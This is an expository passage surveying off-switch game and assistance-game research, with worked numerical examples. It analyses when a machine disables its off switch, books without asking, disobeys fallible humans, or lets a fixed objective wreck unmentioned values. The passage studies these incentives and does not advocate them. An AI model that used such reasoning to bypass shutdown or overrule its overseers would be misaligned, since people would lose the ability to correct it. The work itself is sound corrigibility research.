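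In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the premises about the agent may not hold for real AI systems. If they don't, a machine that is uncertain about human values may have no reason to find out what people want. Neth discusses machines that are averse to risk, have imprecise probabilities, or might update their beliefs wrongly.

Risk aversion here means giving extra weight to bad outcomes, beyond any dislike of large losses already included in the utility function. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, an agent starts from the utility of the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function is the probability itself, the result is ordinary expected utility. If it is the square of the probability, for example, uncertain improvements count for less, and the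 agent is risk-averse.

Suppose throwing away old papers is worth +10 to half of all owners and −50 to the other half, who treasure them, and 5% of answers are wrong. A machine that asks and follows the answer gets −50 with probability 0.025, 0 with probability 0.5 and +10 with probability 0.475. The expected utility is 3.5, so an ordinary machine asks. The machine that squares its probabilities values asking at −50 + 50 × 0.975² + 10 × 0.475², or about −0.2, so it prefers to leave the papers alone without asking, which gives 0 for certain. It can foresee that after a yes, even a mistaken one, it would value throwing the papers away at −50 + 60 × 0.95² = 4.15 and go ahead, so it avoids the question.

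A machine has imprecise probabilities if it uses a range of probabilities because it lacks the evidence to pick one. In the original attic example, 90% of owners want the papers gone. Suppose the owner's answer now comes through a translation program that might always be right, always reverse the answer, or do anything in between. Before asking, the machine expects an average of 4 from throwing the papers away. After either answer, the probability that the owner wants them gone could be anything from 0 to 1. If the machine judges each act by the worst probability in its range, it would then leave the papers alone, for an average of 0. So it refuses to hear the answer and throws the papers away. This is more worrying than the risk-averse case, where the machine's refusal deprives people of a benefit but doesn't expose anyone to a loss.

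The machine may also update wrongly. Suppose owners always answer correctly, but with probability m the machine misreads the answer and does the opposite. This harms owners as much as their own mistakes would, so asking beats acting at once only if m is below the same 5/14. The more confident the machine is to begin with, the smaller the fault rate needed to make asking worse than acting at once. If 99.9% of owners want the papers gone, acting at once averages 9.94 and asking averages 9.99 − 10.04m, so a fault rate of 0.5% is enough.

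Neth notes that exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard in general and, for some problems with continuous quantities, not computable at all. The theorem doesn't hold for an agent that only approximates the update, because for any chance of error above zero, there is some decision in which the agent should turn down free information.

One reply is that designers shouldn't build machines that are averse to risk or use imprecise probabilities. Neth considers this reasonable, but answers that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want machines that share their attitudes. Designers can't rule out faulty updating in the same way. But a machine that knows its own fault rate is right not to ask the question, since its owners do better on average when it doesn't. The objection therefore leaves the comparison of averages intact, but it undermines the further inference that a machine unsure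 of what people want will try to find out.

### How bad a fixed objective can be

The inequality V(π*) ≥ V(π_F) allows a gap of any size, including zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out how much people can lose when a fixed objective omits something they value.

In their model, the world has L attributes that the human cares about, and the human's utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine's objective depends on fewer than L of these attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world until it has maximized this objective.

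Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The machine's objective covers only revenue and quality. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below 0. Utility then starts at 16. As the machine shifts resources towards revenue and quality, utility climbs to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, so the early results look good. But as the shift continues, utility drops to about 14.1, less than at the start, with revenue and quality at about 7.07 and the other two at 0.

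In that example the floor at 0 limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that lower floors can make the damage as large as you like if, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Suppose this condition holds and the machine maximises an incomplete objective that is continuous and rises with each attribute it mentions. Then for any level u, however low, the machine eventually drives utility down to u or below if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, the machine can maximise some incomplete objective without this happening.

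Suppose utility is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, where x and y are two attributes whose sum can't exceed 0. When both are 0, utility is −2. A machine that maximises x alone pushes y down to its minimum. If that minimum is −5, utility falls to about −32, and if it is −10, to about −1,024. But if utility were x + y, each unit of y lost would be offset by a unit of x gained, and utility would stay at 0 whatever the minimum.

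Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that their condition holds if there are diminishing returns, so that putting more resources into an attribute brings ever smaller gains, shrinking towards zero. The proof also relies on two technical assumptions about the utility function and the resource limit. Many things that people value probably have roughly diminishing returns. Whether the floors are low enough is an empirical question, and "arbitrarily low" doesn't mean that every incomplete objective ends in catastrophe.

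An objective can also fail badly without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a machine that passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, M, but the machine must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose this lasts 1,000 steps, and the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a small reward of its own, M/20 per step. Going for the goal then earns less than about M/950 per step, even counting the rewards collected on the way, while staying in the intermediate state earns M/20 per step. So the machine stays there and never reaches the goal.

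These results compare a wrong objective with the true one, so they don't show that a learner escapes the problem. If every preference type that a machine considers possible leaves out community well-being, its average reward function leaves it out too, and the theorem applies once the machine's beliefs have settled. But the machine that maximises R̄ under a good prior omits nothing. It falls short of the learner only by the value of the information it ignores, which is 3.6 in the attic example with 10% errors.

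Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the damage without making the machine uncertain about human values. If the machine holds constant every attribute that its objective omits, any gain in the objective is a real gain, though this is hard to do for a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

Alternatively, the human can replace the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a machine that wrecks an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain must be switched off at once. But if the machine never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the human steps in, the human can improve things by always naming the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. Each round then leaves the human better off, until the leading attributes matter equally. Combining both methods, with suitably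 chosen attributes, leads to the best possible state. All of this requires a machine that lets people change its objective.

### Learning a reward function first and then fixing it

A designer might try to combine the two approaches by having one component learn what people want and another pursue it. Rohin Shah, then a research scientist at DeepMind, called this design reward learning in an interview on the podcast TalkRL about his paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. The first component interacts with the human and produces a probability distribution over reward functions. The second maximises expected reward under that distribution, without asking the human any more questions. By the equivalence above, the second component behaves like a fixed-objective machine with the reward function R̄, calculated from what the first component learned.

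Shah and his colleagues proved that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game restricted to be "two-phase" and "communicative". In a two-phase game, all the communication comes before any of the acting. Turner and colleagues, who take their definitions from the same paper, explain that in a communicative game the human's actions only send information and don't affect what happens in the world. Dropping these restrictions gives the machine more policies to choose from, so on average it can't do worse. Shah described three ways it can do better.

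A machine can plan around answers that it doesn't have yet. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, ask Alice when she comes home, and then add the filling. Suppose the right pie is worth 9, the wrong one is worth 0, and lateness subtracts 3. If each filling is equally likely, guessing earns 3 on average. If the robot waits to ask Alice before doing anything, it finishes late and earns 6. If it makes the crust first, it earns the full 9. Reward learning rules out that plan because the robot acts before it asks.

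A machine that learns preferences while planning its actions can also limit itself to questions relevant to its plans. Any question about Alice's preferences helps to estimate θ, even one about where she would like to hide if Martians landed. A component whose only job is to learn θ can't recognize that question as a waste of her time, but a machine that plans and learns together can postpone it until a Martian landing seems likely.

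The machine can also learn from what people do while it is helping them. A robot loading the dishwasher might see Alice collecting ingredients for a pie and fetch her a mixing bowl. Under reward learning, it would have to watch her bake one pie before it could help with the next.

The loss in that example can shrink if the task recurs often, because a reward learner can catch up between one occasion and the next. The integrated machine's advantage is therefore greatest for tasks that come up once or go wrong irreversibly. Shah added that the paper compares machines that are optimal for their mathematical problem and doesn't address how to build them. His distinction concerns how a system behaves, not how a company trains it, and he said that training on human feedback could produce either kind.

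## The off-switch game and its theorem

The coffee-fetching robot has a reason to disable its off switch. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel devised the off-switch game to work out when uncertainty about human values gives a machine a reason not to disable the switch. The game is a simplified assistance game with a single decision.

### Moves and payoffs

The machine is considering one action, such as booking a hotel, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first, and can act, switch itself off or defer. Acting means going ahead without giving the human a chance to press the off switch, by disabling the switch or bypassing it in some other way.

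| Machine's choice | If the human would allow the action | If the human would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

Because the human and the machine receive the same payoffs, the machine loses from a shutdown only what the human loses, and when U is negative, shutdown spares them both a loss.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Deferring has an expected value of E[π(U)U]. If the machine doesn't ask, its best choice is either to act, for an average of E[U], or to switch itself off, for 0. The incentive to defer is the difference:

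Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, the machine does best by deferring and leaving the switch working. If Δ is negative, it does better by deciding for itself.

The incentive exists only because the human's decision depends on U. Imagine instead a switch that lightning trips half the time, whatever the action is worth. If E[U] is 10, waiting for the lightning is worth 5 and acting is worth 10. If E[U] is −10, waiting is worth −5 and switching off is worth 0. With any other fixed probability, waiting still can't beat the better of acting and switching off, because it only mixes those two outcomes. According to Russell and his co-authors, Nate Soares and colleagues had in effect treated the human as this kind of random switch in 2015, and could at best make a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

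### The theorem for a rational human

A rational human stops the action only if U is negative, so deferring is worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0.

For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average, E[max(U, 0)], is at least E[U] and at least 0. Therefore Δ ≥ 0, which is the first half of Theorem 1.

The second half concerns when Δ is strictly positive. Compared with acting, deferring gains whatever the human saves by stopping bad actions, which averages P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]. Compared with switching off, it gains whatever the human gets from good actions, which averages P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]. Since Δ measures deferring against the better alternative, it is the smaller of these two gains:

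Δ = min{P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]}

If the machine gives some probability to U being negative and some to U being positive, both gains are positive, and deferring is better than either acting or switching off. If the machine is sure that the action does no harm, acting is just as good as deferring, and if it is sure that the action does no good, switching off is just as good as deferring.

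The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, and it holds even if the machine is very confident that the human will like the action. It is close to Good's theorem on free information, with the human's decision as the observation. The proof also shows that the machine has no reason to switch itself off before asking, so the machine remains useful.

### Booking a hotel

Russell illustrates the theorem in *Human Compatible* with an assistant, Rob, that could book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Neth retells the example. Given Rob's information, the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Δ is the difference, 18 − 10 = 8. The formula above gives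 the same answer, since asking has a 40% chance of preventing a loss that averages 20, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

Neth adds a case in which Rob is more confident, with values from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is now worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ is only 0.5.

If the values run from −L to 100 − L and L is no more than 50, Alice dislikes the hotel with probability L/100, and her average loss when she does is L/2. The incentive Δ is therefore L²/200, so halving the probability that she dislikes the hotel cuts the incentive to a quarter.

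| Range of values | Chance that Alice dislikes the hotel | Book without asking | Ask first | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |

The theorem guarantees only that Δ is above 0, and in the last row it is barely above 0. If a question causes Alice 1 unit of annoyance, Rob should still ask in the first case but not in the other two. Alice would probably agree, since few people want an assistant that checks everything. But a small chance that her answer is misleading has the same effect as a small annoyance, so a confident machine can easily lose its incentive to defer.

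### A machine with no uncertainty

Now suppose the machine is certain that the action is worth u. There are two cases:

- If u is positive, acting is worth u and deferring is worth π(u)u. So Δ = −u(1 − π(u)), which is negative unless the human is certain to allow the action.
- If u is negative, switching off is worth 0 and deferring is worth π(u)u. So Δ = π(u)u, which is negative unless the human is certain to stop the action.

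Russell and his co-authors state as a corollary that, for a machine with no uncertainty, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational. (If u is exactly 0, the human's choice makes no difference.) With a rational human, Δ is exactly 0, so the machine is indifferent about deferring. If the machine is certain that the hotel is worth 10 and there is a 1% chance that Alice will refuse by mistake, Δ is −0.1 and the machine books without asking.

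The paper swaps the formulas for the two cases. As printed, they would make Δ at least 0 for every human, however irrational, which contradicts the corollary. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives them correctly.

A machine that overrules people because it is certain can be right to do so. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows that it should drive there safely, and the toddler can't judge whether it is. Giving the child an off switch would therefore be irresponsible.

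A machine that is certain and wrong is dangerous because it calculates Δ from the value it believes the action has, so it will disable its switch as readily as if it were right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the machine estimates the human's utilities from what she communicates. In that model, the machine never disables its switch if the human is fully rational, but if she isn't, it has a reason to leave the switch on only if it is uncertain. The paper advises against using machine-learning models that don't represent their own uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that machines will have settled goals by default, in which case they would lack this reason to defer.

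A machine could also accept shutdown for reasons other than uncertainty. For example, its designer could reward it for shutting down when someone presses the switch. The corollary covers only machines that value the switch for what the human's decision reveals about U.

### Uncertainty against human error

Theorem 2 gives a formula for Δ when the human may make mistakes. It assumes that the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The mean μ is the machine's best guess about the action's value, and the variance σ² measures its uncertainty.

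The derivation uses a property of the normal distribution. If f(u) is its density, then differentiating gives (u − μ)f(u) = −σ²f′(u). Multiply both sides by π(u) and integrate over all values of u. The left side becomes E[(U − μ)π(U)]. Integrating the right side by parts moves the derivative from f to π and removes the minus sign, which leaves σ²E[π′(U)]. So:

E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]

This is the value of deferring. What remains is to subtract the value of the best alternative.

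If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. The terms in μ combine to give −μ(1 − E[π(U)]), and 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that the human stops the action. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. The term in μ is then −|μ|E[π(U)], and E[π(U)] is the probability that the human allows the action. In both cases the probability is that of a correction, meaning that the human does the opposite of what the machine would have done. So one formula covers both:

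Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The proofs in the original paper and in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation swap these cases as well, but their final formula is correct.

The second term is the expected loss from corrections if they were independent of U. Each time a random event, such as the lightning, overturns the machine's best guess, the expected loss is |μ|.

The first term is what the machine gains because corrections depend on U. The slope π′(U) measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when the action is slightly better. If the human's decisions don't depend on U, the slope is 0 and so is the first term. The second term can't be positive, so deferring can beat the alternatives only if E[π′(U)] is above 0, meaning that the human is on average more willing to allow better actions.

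For example, let μ be 10 and σ be 30, which is close to the first hotel case. A rational human's π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so E[π′(U)] equals the density of the machine's beliefs at 0, about 0.0126. The first term is 900 × 0.0126, or about 11.3. The human stops the action 37% of the time, so the second term is 10 × 0.37, or 3.7, and Δ is about 7.6. If σ falls to 10, Δ falls to about 0.8. But if the human tosses a coin to decide, the first term is 0, the second is 10 × 0.5, and Δ is −5 however uncertain the machine is.

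With a rational human and μ = 0, Δ is about 0.4σ, so doubling σ only doubles the incentive, despite the σ² in the formula. As the machine's beliefs spread out, less of the distribution lies near 0, where a rational human's decision changes, so E[π′(U)] shrinks and partly offsets the growth in σ².

Russell and his co-authors apply the formula to a noisily rational human, who chooses better options more often than worse ones and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

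π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here β measures how random the human's decisions are. As β approaches 0 she becomes rational, and as it grows her choices approach coin tosses. The slope is π(U)(1 − π(U))/β, which is small when β is large. It is also small when the human nearly always gives the same answer, because the machine then learns very little from it.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, argue that normal distributions and this model of error are often unnatural assumptions. Their version allows any beliefs about U, and the human chooses correctly with one probability when the action is good and another when it is bad. Deferring then beats acting when the expected losses that the human correctly prevents exceed the expected gains that she wrongly prevents. This calculation needs only the probability that U is negative, the average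 gain, the average loss and the two probabilities of a correct choice. It is exact if, among good actions and among bad ones, the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much is at stake. A noisily rational human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so her case still requires the full average E[π(U)U].

### The cost of exaggerating uncertainty

Since uncertainty strengthens a machine's incentive to defer, a designer might want to make the machine less sure than its evidence warrants. Russell and his co-authors simulated this. In their simulation, a company sells machines to customers whose values of U follow a normal distribution, which the company knows from market research. Each machine also gets a noisy estimate of U from its own customer. The designer can make the machine more uncertain by programming it to treat that estimate as noisier than it is.

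The machines delivered the most value when their uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Exaggerating the uncertainty raised Δ but lowered the value to customers. The loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from.

With a single action and a rational human, exaggerating the machine's uncertainty would do no harm, since deferring is already the best choice. If the human makes mistakes, however, an excessively uncertain machine asks when it should act. If there are several actions, the machine also has to choose which one to propose, and it chooses badly if it ignores what it knows.

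Suppose Alice would like exactly one of several hotels. The right one is worth 60 to her and any other is worth −20. Rob can propose only one, and has a hint that identifies the right hotel 80% of the time. Alice always accepts the right hotel and rejects any other. If Rob follows the hint, asking her is worth an average of 0.8 × 60 = 48. If the designer has programmed Rob to treat the hint as pure noise, Rob proposes a hotel at random.

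| | Follows the hint | Ignores it, 2 hotels | Ignores it, 4 hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of asking | 48 | 30 | 15 |
| Value of booking without asking | 44 | 20 | 0 |
| Δ | 4 | 10 | 15 |

With four hotels, if the machine ignores the hint, its incentive to ask nearly quadruples, but Alice loses more than two-thirds of the benefit. She keeps a working switch and uses it on three out of four proposals. Russell and his co-authors conclude that a machine will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. They expect this problem to get worse as machines make more complex decisions.

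### Keeping the switch and being better off

Discussions of this game often pair the conclusion that the machine has no reason to disable its switch with the conclusion that the human is better off. Russell put both on the same slide in 2019, each labelled a theorem, and in his 2017 essay he connects them with "Furthermore". Both conclusions hold in the game, but they depend on different facts.

The first conclusion is about the machine's motives. It requires that the machine maximise the human's utility and believe that the human will decide correctly. The machine's beliefs about U can be badly wrong, because Theorem 1 holds for any distribution. The real human can also be very bad at deciding, as long as the machine believes otherwise.

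The second conclusion is about the human's outcome. If the machine defers, the real human decides correctly, and the switch works, she gets max(U, 0). For every value of U, this is at least as good for her as having the machine act or switch itself off. This result doesn't depend on the machine's uncertainty, since she would benefit just as much from a machine that always asked because a programmer had told it to. Uncertainty matters because it gives a machine that could disable its switch a reason not to.

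Either conclusion can fail while the other holds. If a hotel is worth anything from −60 to 40, and Rob believes Alice is rational when she actually answers at random, Rob calculates that asking is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 and leaves the switch alone. But Alice gets the hotel half the time, and its average value is −10, so she ends up at −5 on average and would have been better off without Rob. In the original example, where values range from −40 to 60, if Rob disables its switch and books the hotel, Alice is still 10 better off on average than she would be with no assistant.

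*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves this independence for a broader version of the game, in which the human and the machine may each see only part of the situation. A machine is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown without resisting or evading it. Nayebi shows that a corrigible machine can leave the human with negative expected utility, and that a machine can benefit her on average without being corrigible.

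To get from corrigibility to benefit, Nayebi uses three conditions that Carey and Everitt had shown guarantee that the human's expected utility with the machine is at least 0. Obedience means that the machine shuts down when the human tells it to. Vigilance means that the human stops the machine whenever, given what she has observed, stopping has a higher expected utility than going ahead. Caution means that shutting the machine down would not leave people below 0. The machine running the town's water supply lacked caution, because shutting it down would have left the town below 0.

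The off-switch game satisfies all three conditions by construction. The switch always works, and a rational human who knows U is vigilant. Caution holds because the game assigns shutdown a payoff of 0. "The Off-Switch Game" says this is without loss of generality, which is correct for the machine's incentive, because adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change Δ. But the choice of 0 does matter if the baseline is never having had the machine.

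Suppose Alice dismissed her travel agent when she got Rob, and this leaves her 25 worse off whatever Rob does. The values in the original example then become −15 for booking, −7 for asking and −25 for switching Rob off. Δ is still 8, so Rob has the same reason to ask, but Alice would still have been better off keeping the travel agent.

### The limits of a single decision

Russell and his co-authors acknowledge an important limitation of their model, which is that the machine can learn about U only from the human's use of the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from one of them and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* treats the lack of other sources as a third condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

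In the original hotel example, suppose Alice's old emails reveal exactly how much she would value the booking. Rob could disable the switch, read them, and book only if the value is positive. This is worth 18 on average, the same as asking her. If there is any chance that Alice will answer wrongly, asking is worth less than 18 and Rob prefers to read the emails. But if Rob has overestimated how much the emails reveal, Alice can no longer stop the booking.

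The game also treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as one move. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which recasts the game in a more general decision-theoretic framework, likewise interprets a failure to defer as evading interruption. In practice the two can be very different. An assistant that books a hotel without asking may leave its switch intact, so its owner can still turn it off before the next booking. A negative Δ is much more worrying if the machine has to disable the switch to act.

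The other limitation that "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges is that the game consists of one decision. Once Alice has approved a hotel, Rob knows that its value to her isn't negative. If the same choice comes up again and her preferences haven't changed, asking and booking are worth the same, so Δ is 0. In general, each answer makes the machine more useful but gives it less reason to ask again.

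A machine that makes many decisions might also gain by influencing the answers. In an earlier version of the paper, Russell and his co-authors said they expected the connection with the value of information to remove any incentive to mislead the human about her preferences, but left the question for future work. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also leaves repeated interaction an open problem.

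## Human mistakes that the machine models correctly

People misread questions, answer in haste and press the wrong button. A machine can allow for these mistakes if it correctly models how often and when people make them. Suppose that it does, and that its prior over preference types is also correct.

### Models of human error

A rational human always picks the option with the highest value. A noisily rational human picks option a with probability

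P(a) = e^(Q(a)/β) / Σ e^(Q(b)/β)

where Q(a) is the value of a to her, later consequences included, and the sum runs over all her options. This is the off-switch game's formula extended to any number of options, and β again measures how random her choices are. Suppose three hotels are worth 30, 20 and 0 to Alice. If β is 2, she picks the best one 99% of the time. If β is 10, she picks the best one 70.5% of the time, the middle one 26% and the worst one 3.5%. If β is 100, she is almost as likely to pick any one as any other.

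Noisily rational people rarely make expensive mistakes, and their mistakes have no pattern beyond that. Real errors often do. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model several of them by changing one part of the calculation that a perfect planner would make:

- Optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes.
- People with an illusion of control treat likely outcomes as more certain than they are.
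- Loss-averse people give losses more weight than equal gains.
- Myopic people ignore rewards beyond a short horizon.
- Hyperbolic discounters discount the near future steeply and the far future only mildly.

If the machine correctly models a person's error, the error can help it learn what she wants. Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias in 20 small random environments and measured the probability that a machine with the correct model ended up assigning to the true reward function. Every bias except loss aversion, at some strength, let the machine learn more than it could from a rational person. In their driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in her lane whether or not she likes speed, but a myopic driver who likes speed pulls out to overtake, which reveals her preference.

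Random errors can be informative too. If Alice is rational, she always picks the better of two hotels, whether it is worth 1 more to her or 100 more. If she makes random errors with β = 10, she picks the better one 52% of the time when the difference is 1 and nearly always when it is 100, so a machine that watches many of her choices can infer how strongly she prefers it.

The choice of human model also affects how well an assistant performs. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants for a construction game with eight different models of a human player, then tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with models that combined planning with imitation of human play did best, completing more of the building and leaving less work to the simulated player. Assistants trained with rational or noisily rational planners did worst.

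### The toddler and the adult

Russell and his co-authors imagined a self-driving car with a toddler on board. Suppose the car is 99% sure that driving on is worth 10, with a 1% chance that a fault makes it worth −200. Driving on without offering anyone an off switch then has an expected value of 7.9.

A toddler might press the button 20% of the time, whether or not there is a fault. Giving the toddler the button lowers the average from 7.9 to 0.8 × 7.9 = 6.3. An adult might press it by mistake on 1% of normal trips and correctly on 95% of trips with a fault. Giving the adult the button raises the average to 0.99 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 200 = 9.7. The car should therefore offer the button only to the adult, even though its beliefs are the same in both cases.

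### Misleading answers

Neth adds errors to the hotel example. Rob, Alice's assistant, now gets the wrong answer from her with probability e, whether or not she would like the hotel. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or he might hear "no" as "yes" over a bad line.

Let G be the average gain from hotels she would like, P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], and let L be the average loss from hotels she would dislike, P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]. Booking without asking is worth G − L. If Rob asks, Alice gets a fraction 1 − e of the gains and a fraction e of the losses, so asking is worth:

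G(1 − e) − Le = G − (G + L)e

When G is larger than L, asking is better than booking if e is below L/(G + L).

| Range of values | Book without asking | Ask first | Asking stops being best at |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26e | e = 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | e = 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 − 49.01e | e = 0.01% |

The same formula gives the limit of 5/14 in the attic example, where G is 9 and L is 5.

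Neth argues that for any error rate above zero, a machine that is confident enough will book without asking, as the last row of the table suggests. His argument therefore does not depend on an error rate above 1%, which might seem pessimistic. He also doesn't think designers could solve the problem by programming the machine to take every answer at face value, because many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate model of human psychology. A machine that could not model misleading answers would do badly at them.

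However, Neth's example assumes that Alice is as likely to err about a wonderful hotel as about a mediocre one, whereas a noisily rational Alice is less likely to err about the wonderful one. In the −10 to 90 case, asking her remains best until β reaches about 6.6, when she gets nearly 8% of hotels wrong. She wrongly refuses a hotel worth 5 about a third of the time, but a hotel worth 50 only about once in 2,000. So the limit of 1.2% is too strict for people whose mistakes are mostly about things that hardly matter to them.

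Neth worries most about irreversible actions. He borrows Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan, it may not ask. But L depends on the size of a loss as well as its probability. Suppose a plan has a 99.9% chance of being worth 10 and a 0.1% chance of being worth −5,000. Then G is 9.99 and L is 5, so the machine should ask anyone who is wrong less than a third of the time. A machine with a sound prior will therefore consult people about potential disasters even when it is very confident.

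Neth's worry is justified when the machine's prior over human preferences is unsound. Russell and his co-authors wanted a machine that would let people correct it even if its designers had failed to specify those preferences properly. But once people's answers can mislead the machine, whether it defers depends on its prior, which Neth suspects is just as hard to specify as the preferences themselves.

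### Hearing an answer and being bound by it

In the −10 to 90 case with an error rate of 2%, asking Alice and doing what she says is worth 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. If Rob hears her answer anyway and it is no, the probability that she dislikes the hotel rises from 10% to 84.5%. But she would lose only 5 on average if she dislikes it and gain 45 on average if she likes it, so booking is still worth 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about 2.8. Rob therefore books the hotel, even though her refusal was probably correct.

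Good's theorem implies that Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's opinion, but it doesn't cover an off switch, which binds him to her decision. Neth points out that a machine that satisfies all of Good's premises may listen to people and then act on its own estimate of what is best, which he calls "cold comfort".

### The autonomy advantage

Milli and colleagues compare an obedient machine with one that learns about the preference type θ. The learning machine receives a new order in every round. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and θ is the list of weights. An action in one round does not affect the situation in the next, so the machine only has to do its best in each round with what it has learned about θ.

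By their Theorem 1, the best machine's autonomy advantage is never negative, since the machine could always obey. Because values are weighted sums, the machine can find the best action by replacing θ with the average θ under its current beliefs.

By Theorem 3, the best machine obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she is rational, the machine can rule out every θ for which any of her orders would have been a mistake. Her latest order is then the best action under each θ that remains, so it is also best on average. If she sometimes gives a bad order, and the machine's prior doesn't exclude the true θ, the machine eventually learns θ closely enough to recognise such orders and does better by disobeying them.

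That second half holds only over a long series of orders. In a single decision, obeying a fallible person can still be best, as in the attic example with 10% errors. Obedience becomes wasteful because the machine keeps learning while the person repeats the same mistakes.

Suppose a machine makes its owner a drink every morning. The right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Half of owners always want tea and the other half always want coffee, but owners sometimes order the wrong one by mistake. An obedient machine makes whatever the owner orders. A machine that learns makes the drink the owner has ordered most often so far, including that morning's order.

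| Average value of the drink | Obedient | Learner, day 3 | Learner, day 5 | Learner, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner orders wrongly 10% of the time | 9 | 9.72 | 9.91 | 10 |
| Owner orders wrongly 30% of the time | 7 | 7.84 | 8.37 | 10 |

The autonomy advantage approaches 1 for the more careful owner and 3 for the less careful one. By day 5, the machine has gained 91% of the possible advantage with the careful owner but only 46% with the less careful one, whose orders are weaker evidence. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. By their Theorem 2, if the machine's estimate of θ converges on the truth, its autonomy advantage approaches the largest possible value, and it eventually follows orders only when they are optimal.

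Human error makes a disobedient machine more useful and also removes its reason to defer. In the off-switch game these are the same fact, because the autonomy advantage of a machine that acts without asking is its incentive to defer, Δ, with the sign reversed. The two can therefore never both be positive in the same decision. For the −10 to 90 hotel with an error rate of 5%, deferring is worth 38.45 and booking is worth 40, so Δ is −1.55 and the autonomy advantage is +1.55.

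When people make mistakes often enough, the machine that is best for them on average is one they cannot stop. This is a problem for Russell's proposal, which is meant to produce a machine that is good for people and also lets them stop it. A designer could make the machine obey every shutdown order and use its judgement about everything else, but people would then benefit somewhat less on average. Milli and colleagues favour machines that eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but want them to err on the side of obedience for now, because real machines won't have a perfect model of the people they serve.

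### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

Someone who wrongly stops a good action makes a different mistake from someone who wrongly allows a bad one. Wängberg and colleagues keep the two apart. Of their five statistics, p is the probability that the action does no harm, g and ℓ are the average gain and the average loss, and r₊ and r₋ are the probabilities that the human decides correctly about a harmless action and about a harmful one. Acting is then worth pg − (1 − p)ℓ, and deferring is worth:

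p × r₊ × g − (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × ℓ

The paper's main theorem has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but the proof has the correct version. Deferring beats acting if the losses the human prevents, (1 − p) × r₋ × ℓ, exceed the gains she prevents, p × (1 − r₊) × g.

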